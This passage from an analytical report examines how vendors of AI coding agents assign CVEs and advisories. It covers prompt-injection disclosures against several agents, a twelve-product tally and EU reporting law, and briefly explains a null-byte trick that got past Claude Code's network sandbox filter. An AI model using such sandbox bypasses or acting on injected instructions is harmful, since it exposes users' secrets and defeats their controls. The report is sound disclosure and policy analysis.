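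The pilot will do little about quiet fixes in the best-known coding agents, because participants are not allowed to assign a CVE if the product's maker is already a CNA. They could assign one for an agent from a smaller company that isn't a CNA, after giving that company 72 hours to get an identifier elsewhere.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also became a CNA in 2026. The CSAI Foundation announced this alongside its work on tracking AI risks, but the alliance's initial scope as a CNA covers only its own software tools.

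### Design limits and documented behaviour

GitHub called the Copilot leak an architectural limitation, and Anthropic replied that its security reviewer wasn't designed to withstand prompt injection. Neither company publicly said this was why it didn't assign a CVE. VulnCheck's withdrawals are more direct evidence, because they show that an existing CVE can be withdrawn because of an argument about intended behaviour or the threat model.

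OpenAI also separates safety issues from security vulnerabilities in its programmes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety programme accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including prompt injection by third parties. OpenAI (2025) excludes model safety issues, such as jailbreaks, from its CVE policy. An injection report that stays in the safety programme may therefore lead to a bounty and a fix but no CVE.

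The argument that a flaw is by design is weak when the vendor has already tried to build a barrier against it. GitHub's credential filter for Copilot, for example, looks very much like an implied security policy. Anthropic rated the flaw in its own reviewer at 9.4, so it almost certainly thought the flaw affected security.

A vendor that responds by changing its documentation may feel that it has already told users what they need to know. This may be why the flaw Guan reported got no CVE, though Anthropic hasn't explained the decision. The new README warning is a poor reason to leave out a CVE, because it didn't exist when Guan reported the flaw. It does give Anthropic a better argument for closing similar reports in future.

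### Hosted services, automatic updates and partial fixes

Whether a flaw gets a CVE can depend on where the software runs. Under its policy, OpenAI will generally assign CVEs for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its servers. The policy also excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add an extra layer of protection.

Customers can't install updates on OpenAI's servers, but an identifier could still be useful to them because they may need to check for earlier attacks, as with the Copilot leak. The CVE rules recommend publishing a flaw when other people have to act or assess their risk, and they include a tag for products offered only as hosted services. GitHub hosts Copilot's agent, so it may have reasoned as OpenAI does, but it hasn't said so.

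Automatic updates can't fully explain the missing CVEs and advisories either. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* includes a 2025 notice about a flaw that let Claude Code read files and send them out without asking, even though users with standard automatic updates already had the fix. Amazon Q's software normally updates itself too, but Wiz reports that Amazon assigned the GhostApproval flaw a CVE and told customers about it in a security bulletin.

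A partial fix might make an advisory awkward to write, though no vendor has given this as its reason. Google added warnings to Gemini's prompt and Anthropic blocked one command, so neither could truthfully tell users that a new version had solved the problem. But the CVE rules don't require a fix. A record can also identify affected software by date, which would have suited Anthropic's reviewer, since the tool has no numbered releases. Security scanners would have had more trouble matching such a record to a particular installation.

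### Bounty terms and overloaded staff

A published CVE must link to another public account of the flaw, and there is none if the researcher has agreed to keep quiet and the vendor publishes nothing. Anthropic's bounty policy, for example, sets no deadline for giving researchers permission to publish. According to CPO Magazine, CISA's disclosure guidance suggests that organisations state how long such embargoes last.

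None of the coding-agent cases clearly shows bounty terms preventing a CVE, though a researcher bound by such terms might not be free to say so. The CVE Program evidently thinks the problem is real. Since August 2026, its rules have required every CNA to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that interfere with assignment and publication. A CNA that offers no such option loses its right of first refusal.

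The evidence of overload is strong, but it covers the whole industry. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July said their workloads had risen sharply, the pace was hard to sustain and automation had brought limited relief. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that assignment queues were also growing at the CNAs of last resort, so a researcher who appeals a vendor's refusal may face another delay.

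Overload might explain why Windsurf took nearly four months to acknowledge Wiz's report, but it poorly explains the lack of advisories for Comment and Control. Anthropic, Google and GitHub had already assessed and paid for those reports, at least two of them before the surge, and an advisory would have added fairly little work. Automation can also produce replies that nobody intended. Anthropic declined to comment when Wiz asked about its warning for links, then said in July that its triage system had sent that reply automatically.

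### Two quiet fixes in Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a program that blocks any site the user hasn't approved. SecurityWeek describes two ways around it. In the first, a setting meant to block all traffic instead allowed connections to any site. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-66479, on 26 November 2025.

Guan found the second flaw. An attacker could put a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of text, inside a website's name. The sandbox's filter could then approve a name that led to a different server. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that the flaw existed from 20 October 2025 until Anthropic released a fix on 31 March 2026. Guan reported it three days after the fix, and it got no CVE.

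In *Even Claude agrees*, Lyons (2026) reports Guan's complaint that neither flaw had a CVE or advisory specific to Claude Code. The first flaw's identifier covers the sandbox library that Claude Code uses, so a company that scans only for Claude Code might miss it.

Calling the second fix "silent" is slightly harsh, because Anthropic made the code change public on 27 March and had fixed the flaw before Guan reported it. But users had relied for more than five months on a sandbox that could let data out. Those with secrets on their machines had good reason to want to know about the flaw, even if their copy had since updated itself.

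Fixes like this may be common, since vendors don't always assign CVE numbers to flaws that no outsider has reported. OpenAI's policy, for example, covers only vulnerabilities found outside its standard internal security processes.

### Twelve products and four CVEs

The tally includes disclosures that affected products from at least three vendors and whose public accounts indicate whether each product had a CVE. Three disclosures qualify: Comment and Control, Elad Meged's attacks on build pipelines, and GhostApproval. Each row covers one product in one disclosure, regardless of how many flaws the researchers found in it. "Accepted" means the vendor eventually treated the report as a security problem. The outcomes are the latest reported.

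| Product | Disclosure | Accepted | Paid | Fixed | CVE | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Comment and Control | Yes | $100 | Partly | No | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | Comment and Control | Yes | $1,337 | Partly | No | No |
| Copilot Agent | Comment and Control | Yes, after first closing it | $500 | None announced | No | No |
| Claude Code and its GitHub action | Meged | Yes | Not reported | Yes | For one flaw | Not reported |
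| Gemini CLI | Meged | Yes | Not reported | Yes | For one flaw | Yes |
| Codex workflow | Meged | Yes | Not reported | Yes | None reported | None reported; documentation changed |
| Amazon Q Developer | GhostApproval | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antigravity | GhostApproval | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Under consideration | Not reported |
| Cursor | GhostApproval | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
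| Augment | GhostApproval | Acknowledged, but later called expected behaviour | Not reported | No | No | None reported |
| Windsurf | GhostApproval | Acknowledged only | Not reported | No | No | None reported |
| Claude Code | GhostApproval | No | Not reported | Later versions warn | No | None reported |

Vendors accepted nine of the twelve reports, and each led to a payment or at least a partial fix. Four of the nine products had a CVE, one was waiting for a decision and four had none. The Next Web drew attention to Comment and Control because all three vendors had paid without publishing a notice, so those rows are not evidence that paying makes a vendor less likely to publish.

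The tally can't give a rate for the industry. Suppose a vendor receives 100 valid reports, publishes advisories for 90 and argues with researchers about the other 10. If researchers write publicly about 8 of the disputes and only 9 of the 90 that got advisories, disputes would make up 47% of the public write-ups but only 10% of the valid reports. Flaws that a vendor fixes without telling anyone distort the count in the other direction, because they never appear in it.

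CVE counts alone don't show which vendor's software is safer. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* lists 39 published CVEs for Anthropic. A vendor with only three might have safer software, but it might also attract fewer researchers or publish less of what it fixes. A long list can be a sign of openness, and criticising vendors for it would give them a reason to stop publishing.

### When delay protects users

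OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw private until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, so that attackers don't learn about it first. This is a good reason for delay, especially for prompt injection, where someone who reads a description of an attack may be able to write a working version in plain English.

The case for holding back details is stronger when several vendors share a flaw. If Anthropic had published full details of Comment and Control when it paid Guan in November 2025, attackers could have tried the same idea on Google's and GitHub's agents. Privately warning the other vendors and agreeing on a common publication date would have reduced that danger.

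The argument for staying silent is much weaker once a researcher has published the attack, because silence then mainly keeps information from defenders. A public code change weakens the argument in a similar way. Anyone watching Anthropic's repository could have studied the null-byte fix four days before users received it. Even before full publication, a vendor can name the affected versions and tell users which feature to turn off without describing the attack.

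Vendors might also worry about overwhelming security teams with minor notices. Speakers at the CVE forum agreed that only a small share of CVEs need urgent action. But Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued there that the programme exists to give flaws a common name, so growth in the list isn't a crisis in itself. Security teams decide separately what to fix first, and they can't do that for a flaw they have never heard of.

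### What European law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

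These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the authorities don't automatically publish them. The maker must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

The duty to report a vulnerability applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. None of the cases in the tally would have required a report on the published evidence. An unauthorised release like Cline's would probably require one if it happened now to a product the Act covers, because someone used stolen credentials to add code to the product.

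A broader duty begins on 11 December 2027. Once a security update is available, makers will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the products it affects and what users should do. They may delay this if the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. This duty comes much closer to banning silent patches, but it doesn't require a CVE. Services that run entirely on a vendor's servers may also fall outside the Act.

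### Shared records for AI flaws

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Many policies accepted reports about unauthorised access to data but excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. The study covered written policies, which may differ from how companies handle reports.

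*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers and a shared system that sends each report to every company it may concern. Such a system would suit coding agents because researchers have repeatedly found the same weakness in several of them. It could also record a successful injection before anyone decides whether the flaw qualifies for a CVE. The organisers would have to keep unfixed attacks confidential and find people to check the reports, which is already difficult for the CVE Program.

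Anthropic already does part of this for flaws that its models find in other people's software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, and it counted 733 CVEs and GitHub advisories (Anthropic, 2026). It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details.

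Anthropic covers reports about its own products under a separate policy. A similar ledger for Claude Code would let outsiders see how many reports Anthropic had received and how long each had been pending, without helping anyone attack the product.
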